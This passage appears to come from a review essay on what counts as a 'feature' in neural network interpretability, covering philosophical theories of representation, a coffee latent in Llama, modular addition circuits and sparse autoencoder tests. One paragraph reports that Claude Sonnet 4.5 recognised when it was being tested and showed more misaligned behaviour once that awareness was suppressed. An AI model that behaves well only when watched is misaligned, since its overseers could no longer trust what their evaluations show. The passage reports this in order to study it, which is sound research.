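We can see the problem by measuring how much information the coffee latent carries. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "coffeeshop" ten times, "coffin" ten times and no other references to coffee, and the latent responds to exactly those 20 words. Its activity carries about 0.14 bits per word about whether the word contains "coff", but only 0.06 bits about whether the word refers to coffee. If we always took a state to represent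 whatever it carries the most information about, the state would represent the exact set of things that activate it, so it could never be wrong.

Dretske's solution was a learning period. While someone learns what a dog is, a teacher corrects them until an internal state becomes active only for dogs, and this fixes the state's content. After the learning period, a horse can activate the state by mistake. Fodor objected that a horse seen in poor light during the learning period would have activated the state too, so even then the state carried information about "dog or horse in poor light". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) considers Dretske's project the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, but also locates its difficulty in the learning period.

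To apply this theory to the latent, we would look at what activated the corresponding direction while Llama was learning. This is unlikely to support the label, because ordinary text mentions coffins as well as coffeeshops. Researchers could train a model on text that never mentions coffins and then test it on text that does, which would be closer to Dretske's lessons. But Fodor's objection would still apply, because a mention of a coffin would have activated the direction if the training text had included one.

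### The frog's dinner

In teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A heart can fail to pump even though that is its function. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something and sometimes fail to indicate it, which makes mistakes possible.

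Philosophers have argued about how this applies to the frog, whose optic nerve has fibres that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at a fly, but also at a small pellet that moves like one, and philosophers disagree about whether the frog misrepresents the pellet.

Ruth Millikan thinks that what a signal represents depends on its consumer, which here is the system that makes the frog snap. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so the signal represents food and is false when a pellet triggers it.

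In Karen Neander's theory, what a signal represents depends on the system that produces it, here the frog's visual system. Evolution favoured cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The pellet fits that description, so the frog's vision has worked properly even though the frog gets no food. Neander thinks this fits the way biologists study frogs. They would look for a visual fault in a frog that snapped at objects of any size, but not in one that snapped at a pellet.

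Fodor doubted that evolution could decide between these answers. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was food, so both descriptions fit the same history of successful snapping. We can partly answer him by separating two stages in the frog's success. The cells respond because the object is small and dark, and the frog then benefits because the object is nutritious. Millikan and Neander disagree about which stage determines the content.

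For the coffee latent, the producers are the earlier layers and the consumers are the later ones. A test based on Neander's theory would vary the input, using coffee words that lack the token, unrelated words that contain it, and nonsense words that contain it. The results so far favour the view that the latent stands for the token rather than for coffee.

A test based on Millikan's theory would determine when the later layers' response to the latent improves the model's predictions. If they make coffee words more likely, predictions improve in text about cafés and worsen in text about funerals, so the latent misrepresents coffins. If they use the latent to handle any word that begins with "coff", it works properly in both cases. The change from "coffin" to "casket" suggests that the later layers use it for coffins, but one example with a strong intervention is weak evidence.

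### Is training a kind of selection?

Teleosemantic theories apply to neural networks only if training gives a network's parts functions. In natural selection, individuals in a population differ, and the successful ones leave more descendants. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights of a single network to slightly reduce its error, without any reproduction or competition within a population.

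These differences may not matter. Pumping is the heart's function because it is why hearts exist, and a similar explanation can apply to part of a network. If recognising "coff" reduces Llama's prediction error, that reduction is why training strengthens the circuit that recognises it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea treats both learning and natural selection as stabilising processes, which keep useful arrangements in place. This extension seems reasonable, though it doesn't give every part of a network a function. Some weights are left over from the random starting values, and others may be side effects of useful changes. Researchers could test the coffee direction by checking copies of a model saved during training to see whether the direction became stronger when it helped with predictions.

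A further difficulty is that a latent belongs to the autoencoder, not to Llama. Training shaped Llama to predict text, but the latent's function is to help reconstruct Llama's activations. Unless the latent matches something Llama itself learned to use, Llama has no state whose function is to indicate coffee.

Donald Davidson's Swampman is a challenge to any theory that explains representation by history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a person. The copy moves and talks as the person would, but it has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the classical teleosemantic view its internal states represent nothing. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from success and failure.

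Suppose someone chose Llama's weights at random and happened to get exactly the trained values. Every probe and intervention would give the same results as for the real Llama, yet on a historical theory this network would have no features that represent anything. If its weights then stayed fixed, it couldn't acquire content through further training as Swampman might, although its states could gain functions if people kept the network because it was useful. An ordinary copy of Llama doesn't raise this problem, because its weights come from the original's training.

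This consequence is awkward for researchers who hope to identify features by examining a network alone. But historical theories have the advantage of explaining why a well-labelled latent in an ordinary network with random weights isn't a learned feature, since training never gave that network's states a function.

### Tasks and maps

Shea's theory combines information and function. On this theory, representations are internal states that have a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation, and take part in processes that help perform a task. To apply it to the coffee latent, we would choose a task that Llama performs, remove the latent and see where performance drops. If Llama gets worse at completing words such as "coffin" and "coffeeshop" but still discusses espresso just as well, the latent's relation to the token explains its usefulness. The answer could differ for another task.

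Yetman objects to tying representation to success. Someone who aligns a map of Toronto with the wrong end of a compass will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that continues when conditions change slightly, whether or not it succeeds. The example shows that a representation need not lead to success every time. It is less clear that success plays no part in determining what a representation stands for, because the map already represents Toronto when the traveller picks it up.

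Another theory is that content depends on structural correspondence. The distances between dots on a map, for example, match the distances between towns. A network might likewise arrange its states so that the relations between them match relations in the world. For the coffee latent, we would look at which directions lie near it. Neighbours for espresso, tea and cafés would suggest that it stands for coffee, while neighbours for similarly spelled words would suggest that it stands for the token.

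Structure alone may not determine what a feature stands for, because the same pattern can match several things. Suppose we want to match three equally spaced states in a row with three equally spaced towns on a straight road. The distances fit equally well whether we match them from left to right or from right to left. A more irregular arrangement would rule out some alternatives, but it would still match anything else with the same structure.

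Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models become more alike because they are all learning the structure of one reality. Researchers test this by calculating how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checking whether different models give the same pattern of similarities. The patterns become more alike in larger and better models, but Landau and Keren point out that this doesn't show what any state represents. They also describe a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models match more often by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some of the more local similarities remained.

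### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett thought that we assign whatever content makes the best sense of what a system does in its circumstances, and that there is no deeper fact about content to discover. His example was a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. At first we might say that the machine mistakes the coin for a quarter. But if its new owners bought it to accept the local coin, we would say that it recognises the coin correctly, though nothing inside it has changed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* quotes his claim that the content of an information-bearing state "must be a function of its function in the system".

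For the coffee latent, we would compare how well each description predicts Llama's behaviour. The description "coffee" predicts that the latent will respond to "espresso" and not to "coffin". The latent does the opposite, as the description "the token 'coff'" correctly predicts. But if a company used the latent to find messages about its coffee shops, we might reasonably call a response to "coffin" a false alarm.

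### Tests for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from this debate into tests. For a state to represent a property, it must meet three criteria:

- *Information.* The state carries information about the property. To test this, we train a probe to read the property from the state.
- *Use.* The model uses that information in its task. We remove the information and check whether the model does worse.
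- *Misrepresentation.* The state can be wrong about the property. We change the state so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the model behaves as if the input had changed in the same way.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies the same three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of faces. One of the network's states indicates whether two faces have the same expression. If that state indicates "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then answers wrongly, it is natural to explain the mistake as a misrepresentation. This explanation is convincing partly because we know what the network is supposed to do.

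The choice of intervention matters. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection can't distinguish a proposed content from a confounding one. This is the method of repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. In the case of the coffee latent, if most words containing "coff" in our test sentences refer to coffee, a probe for coffee can rely on the token. Removing everything the probe uses would then remove information about the token too, so a drop in performance wouldn't show whether the model needed information about coffee or about the token.

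The misrepresentation test is more promising. Suppose we take the sentence "She ordered a tea" and activate the latent at the word "tea". If the latent represents coffee, Llama should continue as if she had ordered coffee. If it represents the token "coff", Llama should complete a word that starts with those letters, perhaps "coffin". The published steering result doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the prompt was about a favourite drink and coffee is the obvious drink that starts with "coff".

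Like other causal tests, though, this one can only compare the contents we think of trying.

Yetman proposes similar conditions but doesn't require that misrepresentation be possible. The state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state must play a causal role in the behaviour. The last condition excludes many accidental correlations. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had, but using the map to find a street has nothing to do with ink. The coffee latent could still meet all four conditions for more than one content, since it might contribute to behaviour related to both coffee and the token. Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient for representation and doesn't claim that they select a single content.

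### Content from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think researchers rely too much on looking inside networks. We can't find out why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads or molecules, because its value depends on how people use it. Their theory, a form of externalism, applies the same idea to content. Two people with identical brains would have beliefs about different liquids if one grew up around water and the other around a different clear liquid.

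Similarly, we can imagine a world where people use the word "coffee" for another drink but write exactly the same sentences about it. A model trained there could have the same weights as Llama, yet its word "coffee" would refer to the other drink. No probe or intervention could reveal the difference. This is a good reason to think internal tests can't fully determine content, but it doesn't make them irrelevant. Cappelen and Dever accept that internal states may partly determine content. Internal tests could show that a latent responds to a token instead of a topic, even if only the outside world determines which drink the topic is.

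They mostly discuss a system's outputs, such as a credit score, and leave the content of internal states as a harder problem. They suggest choosing the theory of content that gives interpreters the most knowledge. If we applied that standard directly to the latent, we would probably choose the token, because knowing about it lets us anticipate the response to coffins.

Cappelen and Dever also consider doing without content. If a reliable system blinks when shown a photograph of a stop sign, we could treat the blink as evidence of a stop sign without saying that it represents one. In the same way, an engineer could use the coffee latent as evidence that a text mentions coffee. They object that we need some reason to expect the correlation to continue. The system may have learned a complicated visual pattern that most stop signs in its training pictures happened to share, and a few pieces of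 tape on a sign could break the correlation, as a funeral notice can for the coffee latent.

### When there may be no answer

Some states may not stand for one thing rather than another. A frog that treats all small, dark, moving things alike may have nothing inside it that distinguishes "food" from "small, dark, moving thing". Similarly, if Llama never distinguishes the token "coff" from another property that always accompanies it, there may be no fact about which of the two the latent represents.

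Labels can suggest distinctions that latents do not reliably make. Ronge and colleagues found five latents in layer 18 with different coffee labels, including one for cafés and another for coffee's cultural significance. They wrote a list of ten suitable terms for each label and compared the latents' rescaled activations. The intended latent responded more strongly than the others to only two of the five lists.

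Some descriptions are still better than others despite this indeterminacy. "Coffee" is a poor description of the layer 29 latent, even if we can't choose between several descriptions that mention the token. Indeterminacy may also matter less for some purposes. Ronge and colleagues recommend paying more attention to what happens when we manipulate a latent and less to what it represents, much as regulators approve drugs based on tests of their effects on patients without understanding every pathway in the body. This is sensible, but researchers can't test every input, so they need some idea of what a latent tracks to decide which ones to try. For example, someone who trusted the "coffee" label would have had no reason to try an input about a funeral.

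Lewis Smith's question about how a feature itself understands a concept can lead to an endless regress. If we answer that another part of the model reads the coffee feature and understands it, we then have to explain how that part understands it, and so on. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of explaining vision with a little person inside the head who watches what the eyes see.

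We can stop the regress by denying that the parts need to understand anything. The system that makes a frog snap its tongue responds to a signal without knowing what a fly is. Llama's later layers can likewise use a latent just by multiplying and adding numbers. If Llama understands coffee, its understanding consists in what all its parts do together, such as answering questions about caffeine and continuing a story set in a café.

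The regress therefore counts against treating a feature as a complete explanation of understanding, but it doesn't show that features have no content. Even if a latent responded to every mention of coffee and never to mentions of coffins, we would still need to explain how the earlier layers recognise coffee and what the later layers do with the result.

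## What do the definitions say about networks whose workings are known?

The definitions are hard to test on a language model because nobody has an independent list of its features. We can check them more directly on small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, and on artificial data generated from a known list of features.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task. The network has an embedding of 128 coordinates for each number, an attention layer that combines information from the two inputs, and a middle layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs,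 and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds *a* and *b* in four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113.
2. The attention and middle layers find the position of the sum, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar formula for the sine.
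3. For every possible answer *c*, the last step calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds these scores over all the circles, and the network picks the answer with the highest total.

This network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answer, which would score 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

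The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The last step depends almost entirely on the neurons' activity along ten directions, two for each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine accounts for at least 93% of the variation in that activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the network's loss halved. When they removed the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions worse, while removing everything except those five improved them.

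The pattern also appears in other networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five frequencies, one of which is a constant, make up 98.5% of the embeddings' energy in a transformer that adds modulo 97. In simpler networks without attention, the figure was about 75%.

### Three accounts of the middle layer

Nanda and colleagues ran every possible input through the middle layer and found that the results fitted products such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*). They therefore knew what the layer calculated, but not how. They first described it as multiplying sines and cosines, although a ReLU neuron can't multiply two numbers directly.

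One of the researchers later suggested how several neurons together might do it. Any product is a difference of two squares:

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

The product of two numbers equals the square of half their sum minus the square of half their difference. For 3 and 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A few ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight segments, so the layer could calculate both squares and subtract one from the other.

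Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a third method in closely related networks. These networks add modulo 59, and their attention layer always gives the two numbers equal weight, so it averages their positions on each circle. If the numbers are at 40° and 80°, the average points towards 60°, but their sum is at 120°, so the middle layer has to double the angle.

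Each neuron has a phase φ, which determines the angle at which it is most active. Its effect on the score for each answer also follows a wave, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their combined effect would be

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs, apart from a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. A real network has only a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the error was 3–5%.

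The method gives weak scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, because their average is then close to zero. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's second-strongest frequency, which is usually double its main one, compensates for these weak scores. The main frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, so someone looking only for the dominant pattern could easily have dismissed the second frequency as noise.

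Yip and colleagues did not test the original network, whose attention varies with the input, so the integral may not be the final account of it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in a simpler network as a vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the evenly spread phases cancel the noise.

In all three accounts, the layer finds the position of the sum on each circle, but the accounts differ on which variables it uses to do so. The first treats cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) as a variable of the algorithm, and the second treats the squares as variables. In the third, each neuron just samples one point on a curve. If features are units of the network's algorithm, researchers could therefore list the features at the layer's output long before they could list those inside it.

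### Numbers, directions or circles?

Researchers who agree about the algorithm would still list different features, depending on which definition they use. To add two numbers modulo 113, a person would probably add them and subtract 113 if the total is above 112. If features are concepts people can name, "the total is above 112" is an obvious candidate, but the network's algorithm has no step that uses it. "The first number is 37" is a better candidate, since every number has its own embedding. Mathematicians can name the circles too, but few people would have thought to look for "position on the circle with frequency 14".

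If features are directions, the ten directions for the cosines and sines seem to qualify, though the planes that contain the circles are better candidates. We could turn both axes of any circle by 20° without changing its plane, and the new axes would describe the same weights equally well, so the algorithm gives us no reason to prefer the original ones.

The statistical test that Engels and colleagues used for circles of weekdays would instead count all five circles as a single ten-dimensional feature. The test can't split them because all five are active for every number, and a number's position on one determines its position on the other four. Yet most neurons in the middle layer work mainly with one frequency.

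If features are sparse latent variables of the data, they are probably the numbers, because each input contains only two numbers but has a position on every circle. A sparse autoencoder would also tend to learn the numbers, because its sparsity penalty would be lower for them. If each circle has a radius of 1, each number's vector has a length of √5, or about 2.2, so a latent for that number alone would have a penalty of 2.2λ. Latents for the cosines and sines, with separate ones for positive and negative values, would have an average penalty of 6.4λ. An autoencoder with at least 113 latents could therefore describe the embeddings sparsely and accurately without showing how the network adds. This is a prediction, since no published study seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder on this network.

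The shortest description could instead use the circles. With 8 bits per coordinate, a dictionary of 113 numbers takes 115,712 bits, and a dictionary of ten directions takes 10,240. If the sender and receiver know the rule that places numbers on circles, either dictionary needs another 6.8 bits per input to identify the number. Without the rule, the sender using the ten directions has to state ten strengths per input, which takes 80 bits, and the dictionary of numbers gives the shorter total after about 1,400 inputs. Beyond that point, compression would lead us to the circles only if we already knew the rule.

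The definition based on a large enough network is harder to apply. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found that most used three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all possible values. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes how circles compete during training, and how those that start with a large signal are more likely to survive. So in networks of this size, no particular frequency reliably gets its own neurons. But He and colleagues used 512 neurons for addition modulo 23, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. If larger networks did the same for addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies would be features, including the 51 that the original network hardly uses. Each frequency would also have many neurons with different phases, rather than a single dedicated neuron.

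Whole numbers clearly qualify as features under the causal definition, since replacing the embedding of 37 with that of 40 should raise the answer by three. It is less clear whether a single circle qualifies. Moving 37 to the position of 40 on one circle leaves the other four at 37, and we can predict the result only if we already know the algorithm. The definition excludes a sixth frequency in the embeddings, which is strong enough that a probe might find it but which later parts of the network barely use.

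### Planting features and looking for them

Researchers can also make artificial activation vectors from a list of directions and check how many of those directions an autoencoder finds. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, most types of autoencoder missed most of the directions. They did not compare these results with a random dictionary, but we can estimate how one would do. In their 100-dimensional space, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a planted one would typically have a similarity of about 0.35, and almost never above 0.8. So even the autoencoders that found only 7–9% of the directions in the more realistic version of the test did far better than chance.

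Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models. Many of the scores were close, but the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at rebuilding the activations in all 30 comparisons, at finding a single latent for a concept in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. With only three runs of each version, some of the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

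*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" and "dog" might. On average, 34 are active at once. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They can't recover every feature, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how accurately each latent detects the planted feature it most resembles. Their score combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

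The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad latents before narrow ones, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple readout could recover most of the information. The matching pursuit autoencoder reconstructed its inputs most accurately but learned poor latents. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents got worse, apparently because it used the overlaps between directions.

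Training details may affect these results a lot. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings and a different measure of recovery, and Matryoshka autoencoders came last of the four types they tested. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in another artificial test, autoencoders fully recovered the planted features only when those features were extremely sparse.

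Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that autoencoders would struggle even if the linear representation hypothesis were exactly right. Their test justifies that conclusion, but it can't show that the hypothesis is right, because they built the data to satisfy it. The "true" features in these tests are the directions that researchers added together to make the data, so the tests assume that features are sparse latent variables with one direction each.

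This assumption also determines how finely to divide the features. In the planted hierarchies, "dog" is always active when "golden retriever" is. Sparsity therefore favours a single latent for the sum of their directions, as it does for "blue square". The benchmark counts this as an error only because it lists the two directions separately.

### Features that the network doesn't have

Another test is to build a network by hand and compare the features a method finds with the network's known parts. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a layer that calculates the absolute value of each coordinate *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained to imitate this layer normally learned these two units for each coordinate.

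Olah then made one input much more common than the others. It had a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent specifically for this input, although the layer applies the same computation to it as to any other. Sparsity again explains this, because the one latent can replace three ordinary ones.

Whether the new latent is a mistake depends on the definition of a feature. If features are sparse latent variables of the data, the latent can reasonably be called a feature, because the repeated input is a common component of the data. It is a mistake if features are units of the network's algorithm, which is the assumption behind Olah's test.

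We can detect the error by making small changes to the input. If we raise the first coordinate slightly, the real layer raises only the first output, but the special latent raises the first three. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the special latent disappeared, though some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as very preliminary, and a penalty that works for this layer may not work as well for a layer with superposition.

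*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem in a toy model that handles true-or-false values. Cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same output. This test also relies on the computational definition, because the replacement would be good enough for someone who only wanted to predict the output.

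Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoders on sentences about Mary and John. They took the "true" features to be concepts that people can name and that causal evidence supports. They warn that in some other tests, including one on a board-game model, the concepts researchers treat as the true features may not match what the model computes.

### The seven definitions compared

If we combine each definition with the claim that networks contain features of that kind, we get predictions that could fail:

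| A feature is | Procedure | Circularity | A prediction that could fail | Evidence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concept that people can name | Compare neurons or latents with labels, or train probes | None if we list the concepts first, but we need a rule for what counts as a concept | Most latents have a good label | Weak: labels explained about half the latents in one autoencoder well, and latents from random networks can score well too |
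| A direction in activation space | Train linear probes, or steer along a direction | Circular if we count only what is linear as a feature | Every feature is a single direction | Against: circles in language models and modular addition, and onion representations in small recurrent networks; many other features do fit |
| A sparse latent variable of the data | Train a sparse autoencoder | Circular if we choose its settings by whether the latents look like features | Autoencoders recover the true variables when these are sparse and linear | Mostly against: many types miss most planted directions, though TopK found nearly all of them in the simplest test |
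| What a large enough network would give its own neuron | Train larger networks and look for dedicated neurons | "Dedicated" can presuppose a list of the other features | Properties get their own neurons as networks grow, and keep them | Mixed: some do, some seem to split, and many change little |
| Whatever changes behaviour in the right way when altered | Remove, add or swap internal states | Circular if we decide what the right effect is after seeing it | Interventions have the effects we predicted, including on new kinds of input | Mixed: many succeed, including in Othello-playing networks, but some work through dormant pathways and flexible translations can fail on new inputs |
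| A unit of the network's own algorithm | Trace the computation, or split up the weights | None if we can measure simplicity without knowing the units | The number of units stays the same when a method has room for more | For, in one small language model, but that decomposition is incomplete |
| An item in the shortest description of the activation vectors | Count the bits for each dictionary at a fixed error | None in the bit count, but finding the best code may require knowing the features | The same dictionary wins under any reasonable code and for any amount of data | Against, in worked examples with coloured shapes and modular addition; small blocks did beat single directions at two error limits in an image model |

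## Does interpretability need a single definition?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the lack of an agreed definition of "feature" is a problem. Realists think a network has one true set of features, which better methods could find. Pluralists think there are several correct ways to divide up the same network. Pragmatists care whether a proposed feature helps them predict or control a model. Others would rather avoid the word and describe what the network computes.

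### One true set of features

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out working assumptions that many interpretability researchers share. They assume that networks store the variables of a computation in their activations, that later layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can partly understand. If this is right, the variables exist whether or not anyone finds them.

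Williams and colleagues find the same assumption in the field's wording. Bereska and Gavves refer to "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints", which implies that the networks already have divisions to follow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists can't see but need in order to explain what they can see. In their view, a faithful explanation of a network has to match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both get 5,050, so an account of the second program would correctly predict the first program's answer but would be wrong about how the first program got it.

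A model's internal steps matter most when it meets something new. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that only one way of dividing CLIP into parts is correct. Kästner and Crook think the relevant parts depend partly on the investigator's goals.

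Realists also have to deal with incompatible explanations that fit a network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this problem. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and sometimes a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Neither refutes realism, because in the first case we need better evidence, and in the second the true account includes all the pathways.

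Equivalent descriptions are a harder problem for a realist. We can give a point's position as (3, 4) or as a distance of 5 at an angle of about 53°, and neither description is more correct than the other. Joshi and colleagues use this kind of example to support a more modest realism, which treats whatever all the equally good descriptions share as real. For coordinates, that includes the distances between points. For a network, it might be a subspace that autoencoders keep finding even though their latents differ. It might also be an algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that algorithms can stay much the same across models of different sizes while the parts that carry them out change. This seems to be the most defensible form of realism, but accepting it means no longer expecting to find a single list of features.

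### Several correct divisions

Williams and colleagues base their pluralism on the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. The firing of a neuron is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, but a complicated process of channels opening and closing in an account of the neuron itself. Neither account is more real, and which one we need depends on what we want to explain.

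On this view, feature splitting need not be a defect. When a latent for base64 in one dictionary splits into latents for letters, digits and encoded text in another, both dictionaries may be right. We might use the broad latent to detect encoded data and the narrow ones to predict the next character. But pluralists don't have to accept every decomposition. Williams and colleagues would judge each one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

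Some differences between dictionaries are gaps rather than differences in detail. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). Pluralism gives us a reason to stop insisting on uniqueness, and perhaps on atomic units. But they also describe a large autoencoder with latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

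### Features as tools

Joshi and colleagues contrast two standards for an explanation. It is *ontologically faithful* if it describes what is really in the network, and *instrumentally adequate* if it serves its purpose. If steering along a "deception" direction reliably makes a model more or less deceptive, the label "deception" is instrumentally adequate. To be ontologically faithful, the label would also have to describe something the model uses in its computation. A label can be useful without meeting that standard, just as contour lines help walkers judge how steep a hill is although there are no lines on the hill.

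Researchers often seem to claim the first standard after meeting only the second. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. But one of their illustrations is mistaken. They write that removing part-of-speech information had little effect on BERT's predictions, whereas Elazar and colleagues found a large effect in their main experiment. Information about where a phrase starts would have been a better example, because a probe could read it but BERT's final layer didn't seem to use it.

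Pragmatists think that instrumental adequacy is often enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers could use it without deciding whether it was a true feature.

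The DeepMind team also regrets judging autoencoders in 2024 mainly by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. It learned more from testing them on specific tasks. The team had expected probes built from a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Latents were, however, good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model knows any facts about a particular person.

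Success on one task may not carry over to another. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and miss every subtler lie. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test result but fail elsewhere. This seems right, so pragmatists can't ignore what is in the network, but they may need to understand only the mechanism they rely on.

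### From memorised inputs to variables

Another proposal describes the three ways of counting features in the 1,000 pictures of coloured shapes as points on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a single memorised input. In the middle, each feature is a group of inputs the network treats alike, such as blue squares. At the other end, each feature is a variable the network computes with, such as colour or shape.

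Each way of counting has its uses. No general principle predicts a celebrity's birthday, so a description of what a model has learned may need a separate item for each birthday. When a network has few enough possible inputs, we can also test them all. For example, we can run the modular addition network on every pair of numbers and learn exactly which ones it gets right, without knowing how it adds.

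Software testers often divide possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then try a few from each. If we could show that a network treats all blue squares alike, and the same for the other three kinds, four tests could replace 1,000. But the number of groups doubles with each independent yes-or-no property, so twenty properties give 2²⁰, or more than a million, groups.

A description in terms of variables would need only 20 items in that case, and it could predict how the network handles an untested combination. But variables are much harder to establish, as the three accounts of one layer in the modular addition network show. A large model may need all these kinds of description, because it can both memorise birthdays and calculate sums.

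If all these things can be features, it may be clearer to avoid the word when it causes confusion. We can ask instead what the network computes, and which parts we would mention in a short description of that computation. The framework of Joshi and colleagues shows how this might work. Instead of saying that a model has a refusal feature, we could make one of three claims:

- Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
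- Changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- In this particular conversation, a different activation would have made it refuse.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, and we can test the first two without agreeing on what a feature is. This advice would prevent many arguments. But someone who wants to describe a whole model still has to decide how to divide it up, which means deciding what counts as a feature.

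### "We listed all the model's features and none is dangerous"

Suppose a developer makes this claim before releasing a model. It is a guarantee only if the list is complete, every dangerous behaviour would depend on something that belongs on the list, and we would recognise the danger when we saw it. Under most definitions, a complete list isn't enough:

| If features are | What could go wrong with a complete list |
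|---|---|
| Concepts that people can name | The danger comes from structure that nobody has named |
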